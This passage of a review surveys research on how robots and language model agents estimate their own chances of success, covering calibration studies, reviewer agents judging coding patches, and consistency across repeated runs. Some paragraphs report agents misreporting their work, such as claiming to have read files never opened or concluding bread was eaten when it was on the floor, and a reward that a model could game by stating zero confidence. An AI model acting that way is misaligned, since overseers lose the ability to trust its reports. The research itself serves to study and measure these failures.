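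The checkers took more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with 1,100 for the programs that drove the robot, and the designers still left out a checker for the camera's position because it was too difficult to write. They could have saved some of this effort because violations tend to occur together. For example, a noisy camera also makes the wheels seem to malfunction. The sensor checkers alone performed well and took relatively little work to write.

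Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, acknowledge that designers will miss some assumptions. They use measures of progress to detect the problems that result, because progress tends to slow whatever the cause. They tested a real robot arm that had 300 seconds to arrange nine coloured blocks. In one trial, they moved each block away before the arm could grasp it, a problem that had never occurred in its training runs. A measure such as the time since the last completed move can detect this kind of problem.

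### Assessing the assessor

A prediction based on 15 similar moments is less trustworthy when even the closest matches aren't very similar. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, built a second assessor to estimate whether the first one's prediction of success or failure is correct. It uses four features:

- the average distance between the present moment and its nearest matches in the training data, since familiar situations should be easier to judge
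- the probability that the first assessor gives to the outcome it predicts
- the time used so far as a share of the predicted total, because less can go wrong when little time is left
- the share of the task already completed, for the same reason.

The paper's introduction describes the third feature differently, as a comparison with the time limit, but its formula uses the predicted total.

The second assessor learns from additional runs with known outcomes. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave the first assessor the same data.

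| Assessor | Maze: AUROC | Maze: ECE | Robot arm: AUROC | Robot arm: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First, with additional data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

The second assessor had the lowest calibration error in both tasks, although Platt scaling matched it at 0.7% in the maze. The AUROC values are harder to compare because the first assessor's measures how well it separates successful runs from failed ones, while the second's measures how well it separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. So the rise from 0.774 to 0.948 doesn't mean the arm became that much better at predicting success.

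The two assessors could still be combined. If the first predicts success and the second gives that prediction a 30% chance of being correct, the combined estimate is a 30% chance of success. Cao and colleagues leave how best to combine them to future work.

In the maze, the second assessor performed best with all four features. With the arm, leaving out the first assessor's own probability only lowered the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.941, so the other three features supplied almost all the useful information. The arm's data covered 13,844 moments, but these apparently came from only about 60 runs. Moments from the same run resemble one another, so the effective sample was much smaller than 13,844.

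The method also needs a measure of how much of the task is done. Counting the blocks still to be moved is easy, but a coding agent looking for the cause of a bug may be one minute or one day from finding it.

### What each method can miss

Suppose mud covers the camera before the truck leaves the bakery. A camera checker could detect this immediately, while a surprise index based on the truck's position would stay normal until the truck went somewhere unexpected. If the gang starts waiting in ambush instead, no checker will respond unless a designer anticipated ambushes. The surprise index could detect an ambush that no designer anticipated, but only if the truck monitors the gang's position.

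A surprise or a broken assumption doesn't always affect the outcome. If a truck's model predicted traffic, an empty road is a surprise, but the truck may have been certain to arrive on time anyway. ET-GOA deals with this by simulating the rest of the task. Gautam and colleagues' full method instead uses past runs to predict whether a problem will change the result. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* criticises assumption tracking for not making this prediction, which is fair only for the checkers on their own. The full method is limited by needing past runs with similar problems, while ET-GOA needs a simulator that can represent the new problem.

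A complex agent relies on too many assumptions for anyone to list in advance, but the list can grow as the agent works. In *iAm.md* (2026), a language model agent writes the code that controls a robot, including checks on whether the robot can do what a user has asked. When an attempt exposes an unsupported assumption, the agent revises the checks and keeps those it learned from failures for later requests. With a document relating its task to the particular robot, the agent finished in 50 minutes with 22 failed steps. Without the document, it had 48 failed steps and hadn't finished after 110 minutes. This comparison tests the document, so it doesn't show how much the accumulated checks helped.

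Agents that judge their own progress with a language model or an image-and-text model usually have no stored predictions to compare with what happens. Yang and colleagues tested how well such agents notice trouble by secretly interfering with their actions in simulated rooms, for example by making a held object fall or the lights come back on. The interference produced no error message, but the agent could usually see the effect in its next observation.

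All eight models were fairly good at recognising real progress, but they often failed to notice when something they had already achieved was undone. One agent, running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, picked up a mop and then dropped it because of the interference. It considered only the failed mopping and the remaining steps, and reported with 99% confidence that nothing relevant had changed. Another agent was holding a piece of bread it was supposed to eat. When the bread fell, the agent concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, although the bread was visible on the floor and the agent's hunger level had not changed.

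In the author's comparison, ET-GOA could have detected the dropped mop if the agent had been monitoring what it held. ET-GOA's stored prediction would have assigned nearly all the probability to the agent still holding the mop, so an empty hand would have had a surprise index close to 0.

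## During the task: how a language model agent's confidence moves as it works

Language model agents have no stored predictions to check against, so they need another way to notice trouble. Researchers either ask the agent for a new estimate as it works or calculate one from the text it has written. Some estimates cover whether the latest step was right, and others cover whether the whole attempt will succeed.

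### From single steps to the whole attempt

The simplest way to estimate an agent's chance of completing a task is to multiply the success probabilities of the individual steps. For 50 steps that are each 98% reliable, this gives 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The calculation assumes that the agent repairs no errors and that errors are independent, meaning one mistake doesn't change the chance of another.

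If the agent repairs half its errors, each step is in effect 99% reliable and the chance of success rises to about 61%. If it repairs nine out of ten, the chance rises to about 90%.

The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with some experiments, gives the example of a two-step task that depends on a single coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that states 50% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated about the steps. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance of success, but the true chance is 50% if both steps need heads and zero if one needs heads and the other tails.

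The range is even wider for the 50-step task, where 98% reliability per step means an average of one error per run. The agent succeeds in 98% of runs if all the errors fall in the same 2%, and in none if every run contains exactly one error. Multiplying the per-step probabilities gives the exact chance of success only if each one is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps did.

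Two effects bias the product of an agent's per-step confidences in opposite directions. Errors tend to cluster because an early mistake affects later decisions, and this makes the product too low. Agents also overrate their chance of getting each step right, which makes it too high. Over 50 steps, an agent that claims 99% per step when the truth is 98% gets a product of 61% instead of 36%. Lin and colleagues measured both effects. On short chains of questions, overrating had the larger effect, so the product was too high. On simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps, clustering also had a substantial effect.

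What counts as a correct step can also be unclear. A coding agent might make a sensible edit that rules out the only fix that would have worked. Researchers could define a correct step as one that leaves the agent still able to complete the task. An attempt would then succeed exactly when all its steps were correct, but judging a step would mean working out whether the agent can still succeed, which is what the researchers wanted to know.

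### Carrying uncertainty from step to step

Several methods try to do better than multiplying. *SAUP* (2024) gives each step's uncertainty a weight that depends on the agent's situation, then combines the steps with a root mean square:

U = √( (1/N) · Σ (Wᵢ · Uᵢ)² )

Here Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step i, Wᵢ is its weight and N is the number of steps. Squaring gives the most uncertain steps more influence. If nine steps have an uncertainty of 0.1 and one has 0.9, the plain average is 0.18, but the root mean square with equal weights is 0.30.

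The weights are supposed to identify the steps that matter most, but they may add little. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) tested an adaptation of SAUP for records of agents' actions, not an exact reproduction. Learned weights beat equal weights in only 7 of 15 comparisons, and no version of the method beat the best simple rule in any of them. The best simple rule was hard to beat because it was picked separately for each comparison.

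A method by Tran-Truong and Le, which Lin and colleagues describe, allows for recovery. It treats the agent as moving between a few states until it succeeds or fails. Suppose an agent that is on track has a 10% chance of finishing successfully at each step and a 5% chance of getting stuck. An agent that is stuck has a 20% chance of getting back on track and a 10% chance of failing for good. Otherwise it stays as it is. If r₁ is the chance of eventual success when on track and r₂ the chance when stuck, then

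r₁ = 0.10 + 0.85r₁ + 0.05r₂

r₂ = 0.20r₁ + 0.70r₂

The solution is r₁ = 0.86 and r₂ = 0.57. Getting stuck lowers the agent's chances but doesn't rule out success. The result depends on choosing sensible states and having enough past runs to estimate the probabilities.

Other methods use what the agent learns from its tools. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, plans to update confidence with the formula

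cₜ = δ · rawₜ + (1 − δ) · cₜ₋₁ · γ

where rawₜ is the model's confidence in its current reasoning, cₜ₋₁ is the previous result, and δ sets how much weight the current step gets. The factor γ is close to 1 if the last tool returned the kind of result the model expected, and smaller if it didn't. Suppose δ is 0.4 and both the raw and previous confidence are 0.9. If the result was as expected, confidence stays at 0.9. If γ falls to 0.5, confidence drops to 0.63. This is similar to the surprise index, although γ only compares broad categories such as "success" and "error". Mao has not yet tested the formula on agents.

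Mao also gives an example of a drop in confidence that averaging can hide. In one failed run, confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.61 at the fourth of seven steps and then recovered, so the average was still 0.88. A rule that flags any drop of more than 0.25 caught this run and passed a successful run with an average of 0.93. Two runs are too few to estimate how often such a rule would give false alarms.

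*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, makes a more general criticism of the usual ways to combine uncertainty across steps. Most methods add up the uncertainties of the steps, average them or take the largest. A sum or a running maximum can never fall, yet an agent that books flights should become more certain after it asks the customer for the travel dates. An average can fall, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that has learned something from one that has merely become more fluent.

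On simulated customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 as the agents, averages of stated confidence and of the probabilities the model gave to its own words had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69. On telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply late in the failed runs than in the successful ones.

Progress is also slow because researchers rarely know which of an agent's steps were right. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found only four that label every turn.

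The alternative to combining step confidences is to ask the agent directly how likely the whole attempt is to succeed. Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 questions by searching for documents. At every step, it stated its confidence in the current action and, separately, its chance of getting the final answer right. The direct estimate had an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 for the product of the step confidences. Across four models, stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken, which is a useful predictor because long runs fail more often.

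They also found that good calibration overall can hide bad calibration at particular steps. After a standard correction, the calibration error of Qwen's direct estimates was 0.03 across all steps but 0.26 at the worst step. A supervisor who relied on the overall figure could badly misjudge a run at that step.

### An estimate after every tool call

Barkan and colleagues expected agents to predict their success better as they learned more about a task. They tested this on 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls per task, each running a command or some Python code. After every call, it estimated its chance of fixing the issue with the calls it had left. It gave one more estimate after submitting its work.

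The study covered five OpenAI models and five Claude models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two models. The agents were told they would be judged on the accuracy of their estimates and not on whether they fixed the issue.

All ten models were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Only four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning) were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than after the first call.

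The Sonnet models' AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve and more slowly on the tasks they would fail, so the gap between the two widened at first and later closed. The best time to ask a Sonnet model about its chances was therefore early in the run, after it had seen some of the code but before it became too confident in a fix. Several Sonnet models' estimates also improved markedly when the models reflected on the work they had submitted.

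When an agent stopped early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to the 70th call. The AUROC at every step therefore covers all the tasks, so this pattern doesn't result from easy tasks finishing first.

Reasoning models did about as well as the others or worse, although the researchers had also expected them to do better because they are trained to notice and correct their mistakes. Unlike the experiment on short Python functions, this one allowed hidden reasoning, so a lack of time to think can't explain the result.

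### An outside reader at three points

Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence moved in the opposite direction. They had a separate agent assess each run from its trajectory so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% completion.

| Model | Tasks completed | Mean estimate at 25%, 50% and 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50% and 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
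| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Confidence fell over the run in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". The drop was little help in predicting failure, because the average estimates for successful and failed attempts stayed within five percentage points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence even fell slightly more in its successful attempts (46 points) than in its failed ones (38 points).

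The falling estimates improved calibration. GPT's expected calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.19 because its average estimate dropped from 67% to 47%, closer to the true success rate of 35%. Claude's average fell too far and ended ten points below the true rate. Neither model got better at telling which attempts would succeed, so an engineer who stopped every run with a low estimate would have stopped runs that would have succeeded as well as runs that would have failed.

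Gemini is a possible exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. But it completed only 22 of the 100 tasks, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

### Why the two studies disagree

How an agent's confidence changes depends partly on the model. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o became less confident while the Sonnet models became more confident under identical instructions. But Kaddour and colleagues tested models from three companies and all of them became less confident, which suggests that the design of the study matters too.

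The two studies gave the assessor different roles. Barkan and colleagues' agents judged their own work partway through, in a conversation that already contained their earlier estimates and their reasons for each edit. Kaddour and colleagues' assessor was seeing the work for the first time, and was told to consider whether the approach was sound and to look for signs of confusion. A half-finished repair usually contains failed commands and dead ends, so an assessor looking for signs of confusion will probably find some.

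The assessors may also have given low estimates because the work was unfinished. When reviewers built on the same models saw the finished patches, they gave average estimates of 73% for GPT and 61% for Claude, compared with the assessors' 47% and 17% at the last checkpoint. If the assessors' estimates had been low because of the approach, the reviewers' estimates should have been low too. But the reviewers had different instructions, which may explain part of the increase.

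Kaddour and colleagues also used harder repairs and timed their questions by the share of the run completed. That share is unknown until the run ends because, as Lin and colleagues point out, someone monitoring a live agent can't tell how many steps remain.

Researchers could separate these explanations by having the working agent and an outside reader rate the same runs at the same moments, with the same wording. Neither study did this, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the assessor's role.

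### How tools change confidence

The information an agent gets during a run depends on its tools. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared search, which brings in outside information, with a code interpreter, which runs a program and returns the result or an error. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, without tools, with a tool it was only told how to use, and with a tool it had been trained to use through reinforcement learning.

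The table shows the model's average confidence in its wrong answers, counting only questions that it got wrong in all three conditions. Accuracy on the full set of questions is in brackets. Because the confidence figures cover the same questions in each condition, a change in confidence can't come from the tool making some questions easier.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Told how to use it | Trained to use it |
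|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 0.88 (15.5%) | 0.90 (34.3%) | 0.95 (43.1%) |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | Search | 0.86 (18.7%) | 0.91 (22.4%) | 0.97 (27.4%) |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Code | 0.97 (12.2%) | 0.92 (4.4%) | 0.87 (18.2%) |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Code | 0.97 (15.7%) | 0.90 (5.8%) | 0.88 (19.8%) |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 0.97 (63.4%) | 0.91 (48.6%) | 0.89 (77.0%) |

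Search made the model more accurate but also more confident in its wrong answers. Code made it less confident in them, even where training had made it more accurate. Xuan and colleagues think feedback explains the difference. A faulty program often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the model may treat having searched as evidence that its answer is right.

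This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics. The type of question could account for some of the difference. The model's confidence on mathematics also started at 0.97, so it had little room to rise. Code reduced the model's overconfidence but left it severe, with 87% confidence in wrong answers. Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet agents became more overconfident even though they could run code after every edit.

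Xuan and colleagues then tried to correct the overconfidence by training the model to state its confidence with each answer and rewarding it for both accuracy and calibration. An obvious reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. Under this reward, any answer given with zero confidence scores 0, whether it is correct or wrong, so a model can avoid any penalty by giving a poor answer and stating zero confidence.

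Their own reward removes this overlap:

- correct answer: 1 + β₁ · (1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂ · q²

A correct answer now earns at least 1, and a wrong one earns at most 0. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the model still does best by stating its true chance of being right. The results on Natural Questions show why the gap matters.

| Reward used to train the 3B search agent | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
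|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Correct answers minus squared error | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Separated reward | 45.5% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The second agent looks excellent judged by its confidence scores alone, but it got only about half as many answers right as the first. The separated reward improved calibration less, but without reducing accuracy. The improvement also carried over to factual questions the agent hadn't trained on, where ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.19.

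In these tests, the agents searched a stored 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Xuan and colleagues also tried the trained agents with live web search and found better calibration at about the same accuracy. For agents that used code, the same kind of training reduced ECE from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500, but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on AIME 2024. The models had three to seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and the questions had short answers, so it is unclear how well the training would work for a large agent on a long repair.

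### Disagreement between repeated runs

Another approach is to run the agent several times and see whether it does the same thing, without asking for its confidence at all.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models each answer 200 questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. The agents could search for documents, open them and submit an answer. For each question, Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions the agent took over its ten runs. The last two columns of the table compare how well agreement between runs and stated confidence predict failure, using 100 of the questions and five runs each.

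| Model | Accuracy with one or two sequences | Accuracy with four or more | AUROC of agreement | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | Not compared | Not compared |

Agreement beat stated confidence for all three models in the comparison, and combining the two was no better than agreement alone.

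Part of the gap in accuracy arises because easy questions produce both consistent behaviour and correct answers. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy weakened. It remained significant for three of the models but disappeared for Claude, which was both consistent and correct on about two thirds of the questions, leaving little variation to explain.

An agent can also be consistently wrong, as happened on 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model. On the hardest questions, 52 of the 61 cases of consistent behaviour led to an answer marked wrong, although about 30% of those 52 answers were right but worded differently from the official one. More runs don't help when an agent is consistently wrong, because it makes the same mistake each time.

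For this reason, agreement is more useful for deciding which answers to trust than for improving them. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed gave 87% to 88% accuracy for GPT-5, Claude and Llama, up from 74% to 82% for single runs. This rule left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini gained only about one point from it.

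Agreement also depends on how much randomness the model's settings allow. When they allow little or none, perfect agreement isn't evidence that the answer is right. Gemini at first took identical actions in more than 99% of runs, because the service Mehta used didn't fully apply the randomness setting. In a small test with the randomness turned off, Claude took the same sequence of actions every time and still got 15% of the answers wrong.

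Stopping the runs early saves money but loses most of the signal. Agreement between runs at the second step predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. Three complete runs cost about $0.03 to $0.15 per question, for tasks of four or five steps. When Mehta gave the same models 50 software repairs, the average run ranged from 10 steps for GPT-5 to 82 for Gemini, so repeating those runs would cost far more. Mehta had success rates for only ten of the repairs, so the experiment shows that the models differ in consistency on long tasks, but not that consistency predicts success on them.

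*GraphACM* (2026), which measures how consistent an agent's actions are across runs, warns against using consistency alone to authorise actions with serious consequences, since consistent behaviour can still be wrong or unsafe. Measuring consistency also requires a safe way to repeat the task. An agent can safely answer a question or repair a copy of a program three times, but booking a real flight three times to compare the runs would buy the customer three tickets.

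## After the task: judging the finished work

Once an agent stops, a reviewer can look at the finished product, the full record of the attempt and the results of any tests the agent ran. The outcome is now fixed, so the reviewer only has to judge whether it meets the standard.

In theory, this extra evidence can't make a forecast worse on average, because an ideal forecaster could ignore it. But a real reviewer can do worse if it gives some of the evidence too much weight. This mistake is likely with finished work, because an agent usually submits work that looks right to it, and a reviewer built on the same model will probably find that work convincing even when it is wrong.

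A test run is better evidence of success than how the work looks, but some agents rarely do one. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in every trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a demonstration of the program it had just written. GPT-5 did so in 53% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20% and Gemini Flash in none.

### Estimates before and after seeing the patch

Kaddour and colleagues gave their reviewing agents the task description and the project with the patch already applied. The reviewers could read any file but couldn't run the tests. Some had ordinary instructions to judge whether the patch was correct, while others had to search for bugs first. Each cell with three figures lists the estimate from before the task, then the one from the ordinary review, then the one from the bug search.

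| Model | Tasks completed | Mean estimate | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70%, 73%, 61% | 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 | 0.35, 0.42, 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99%, 77%, 62% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.57 | 0.77, 0.66, 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64%, 61%, 47% | 0.64, 0.55, 0.64 | 0.38, 0.37, 0.24 |

The ordinary reviewers were badly overconfident. When a patch had failed, they still gave it at least a 70% chance in 72% of cases.

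They were also slightly worse at telling good patches from bad ones, as measured by AUROC, than agents that had seen no patch. AUROC was lower for all three models, but none of the differences was statistically significant. If seeing the patch made no difference, all three values would still be lower about one time in eight by chance. It is safer to conclude that seeing the finished patch didn't noticeably help.

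Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer, which then judges how the patch looks instead of considering what makes the task hard. In their example, the qutebrowser task, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the attempt because it couldn't look up the name of a Chromium setting. The reviewer saw a patch with the details filled in, decided that the "logic seems sound" and gave the failed patch 82%. Any patch for this task has to name the setting, and a reviewer without the reference can't tell whether the name is right, so the original risk remained but was harder to notice.

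In simulated rooms, by contrast, Yang and colleagues found that all eight models judged the outcome correctly more often after the task than before it, though they still overestimated how much they had completed. AUROC rose for five models and fell for the other three. The results probably differ from those in coding because an agent can see whether the lights are off by taking a final look at the room, but may not be able to see a fault in a patch until someone runs the program.

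The tests that decide whether a patch works can also be wrong. *SWE-Together* (2026) cites evidence that the tests in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that Kaddour and colleagues used, reject some valid patches. So some of the apparent overconfidence may come from agents correctly approving patches that the tests wrongly rejected. But the tests would have to reject valid patches very often to explain the whole gap. For GPT's average estimate of 73% to be right, 38 of its 65 rejected patches would have to be valid.

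### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

An ordinary reviewer tends to look for signs that a patch is right. The other reviewers were told to find edge cases, failure modes and gaps before estimating the chance of success.

One task was to make the Open Library website return an extra identifier for books. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. An ordinary reviewer noted that the program handled similar identifiers the same way, and estimated an 85% chance that the patch was correct. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further and found that a later function would leave the new field out of the response. It estimated a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

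Searching for bugs lowered the calibration error for all three models, but it cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23 because the reviewers took nearly twice as many steps.

An overconfident reviewer becomes better calibrated when it lowers its estimates, even if it finds no real bugs. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far estimates fell for patches that worked and patches that failed.

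| Model | Fall for working patches | Fall for failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT's reviewers became more pessimistic about all the patches, so they were no better at detecting failures. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further for the failed patches than for the successful ones, which suggests that their reviewers found real problems. With so few tasks, though, differences of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

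If GPT's reviewers only needed to be more pessimistic, a formula could lower their estimates without a bug search. One such formula, Platt scaling, cut the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01, far below the bug search's 0.30. However, Kaddour and colleagues don't describe a separate set of tasks for testing the formula, and if they fitted and tested it on the same 100 tasks, an ECE near zero was almost guaranteed. Fitting makes the average prediction equal the share of patches that worked. Since GPT's estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones, the fitted formula would give nearly every patch about a 35% chance of working.

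The error would probably be larger on new tasks, because a success rate measured on 100 tasks has a standard error of about five percentage points. The error would probably still be well below 0.30 if the new tasks were about as hard as the old ones.

The bug search also made the three models disagree more. They agreed on 44% of the tasks, down from 87% before the attempts. When they agreed, they were right 38% of the time, up from 13%, so agreement was still a poor reason to trust their forecasts.

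Taking the lower of the estimates from before and after the task, the rule described earlier, improved calibration for GPT and Claude less than the bug search did. Taking the higher gave the best AUROC of any method for both models, at 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, but also made them the most overconfident. An engineer who only wants to rank patches for review might prefer the higher estimate, but its advantage is small for a sample of 100 tasks and may not hold up on new ones.

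### Whether agents favour their own work

A reviewer built on the same model as the coding agent might overrate patches because it would have written them the same way. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini review both their own patches and each other's.

GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both reviewers rated GPT's patches higher, which may partly reflect quality, since GPT completed more of the full set of tasks. Self-preference can't be the main cause of the overconfidence, because the reviewers were also overconfident about the other model's work.

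These reviewers were separate runs that saw the patch for the first time. Many people instead ask a coding agent to check its work in the same conversation, which introduces another bias. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had models write patches and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. When the model rated a patch in a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. Ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones.

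Simply telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference. The bias came mainly from the patch's place in the conversation, so a user can largely avoid it by asking for the review in a new one. But this doesn't guarantee a good review. Kaddour and colleagues' ordinary reviewers also started in new conversations, and their best AUROC was 0.58.

### Predicting success from the whole run

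A reviewer that reads the finished work may miss signs of trouble in how the agent produced it. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, look for these signs with a method called *Holistic Trajectory Calibration* (HTC). HTC uses the probability the model gave to each token as it wrote, over every step of the run, instead of asking the model for its confidence.

HTC summarises these probabilities in 48 features, which fall into four families:

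- how the model's confidence changes from one step to the next
- how much it varies within a step
- what it is like in the first and last steps
- the overall shape of the run, such as the number of steps and their length.

It then calculates the chance of success as

C = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of features, w is a list of weights and σ converts the weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1. HTC learns the weights from past runs that someone has marked as successes or failures. A reduced version drops the features that contribute little. Zhang and colleagues chose such a simple model because agent runs are expensive to collect. With 100 to 400 training runs, it made smaller and more consistent errors than neural networks did.

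They tested HTC on eight benchmarks, most of which consist of short-answer questions. The agents could write and run code to use tools. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the answers and agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time. The table gives results for three of the benchmarks, with ECE first and AUROC second. "Last step" is the model's average token confidence in its final step, corrected by temperature scaling, a one-parameter formula.

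| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Last step | HTC, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.12, 0.66 | 0.07, 0.70 | 0.07, 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.45, 0.59 | 0.14, 0.61 | 0.10, 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.66, 0.61 | 0.44, 0.63 | 0.03, 0.64 |

The gain in AUROC on the first two benchmarks suggests that the rest of the run contains information that the last step doesn't. The huge improvement in calibration on Humanity's Last Exam is less impressive than it looks. In its usual form, temperature scaling can lower confidence towards 50% but no further, which helps little when an agent gets very few questions right. HTC and Platt scaling can both learn that low success rate from the marked runs, so Platt scaling would have been a fairer comparison. HTC's AUROC on this benchmark was only 0.03 above that of stated confidence.

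The most useful features depended on the task. On GPQA, the first and last steps were the most informative. On SimpleQA, changes between steps and instability within them mattered as well, perhaps because an agent can go wrong while searching or while putting the answer together.

HTC sometimes works on tasks it wasn't trained on. A version trained on SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, than one trained on HotpotQA. But on GPQA, the SimpleQA version's ECE was 0.30, three times that of a version trained on GPQA. A version trained on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, ranked answers to the harder Humanity's Last Exam as well as one trained on that exam, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.65 for both, because the warning signs it had learned still applied. But its ECE was 0.50, compared with 0.03 for the version trained on Humanity's Last Exam, because the two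 exams have different success rates.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on seven of the benchmarks and tested it on the eighth, GAIA, whose tasks require planning and tools. Its ECE was 0.12, better than the 0.14 of a version trained on GAIA, but its AUROC was worse, at 0.65 compared with 0.69. Its Brier score was 0.245, slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by giving every task a 50% chance.

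HTC needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with a model whose provider doesn't release them. Its success on short questions doesn't show that it would work on a long software repair, where the model may write fluent code based on a wrong assumption.

### People and language models compared

People can use the experience of doing a task to judge how well they did. For example, they may feel less certain of an answer that came slowly. Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016), in *Metacognition about the past and future*, cite evidence that people rely on different cues when they judge their performance before and after a task.

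Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, tested whether doing a task also helps language models estimate their scores. People and chatbots guessed what 20 sketches depicted, answered 22 trivia questions and answered 30 questions about an unnamed university. They estimated their total score before and after each task, without being told which answers were right. The table gives the average difference between the actual scores and the estimates made before and after each task.

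| | Sketches | Trivia | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95, 2.36 | 3.51, 3.72 | 4.84, 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 1.47, 3.67 | 3.39, 3.42 | 6.39, 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10, 13.47 | 4.94, 6.65 | 1.57, 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | Not tested | 2.15, 1.44 | 1.08, 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | Not tested | 2.50, 2.07 | 3.98, 3.64 |

Gemini's result on the sketches is the most extreme. It predicted that it would get 10 right, got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14, even though it had just rated its confidence in each guess.

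Cash and colleagues conclude that people generally learn from doing a task and that most of the models don't. The evidence for people is weaker than this suggests, because their estimates clearly improved only on the sketches. The evidence for the models is also mixed, since Haiku improved on both of its tasks, while Sonnet improved on one and got worse on the other. The models were free chatbots from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't describe current ones. But the results for ChatGPT and Gemini resemble Kaddour and colleagues' finding that seeing the finished work doesn't reliably improve an estimate.

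### Reports of work that the agent didn't do

Agents usually finish a task by reporting on their work, often claiming that it is complete, and rarely give a probability. A false report can be an honest error or a misreport. The qutebrowser reviewer made an honest error, since nothing it had seen showed that the patch would fail. An agent that says it read a file it never opened has misreported its work, because the claim conflicts with its own record.

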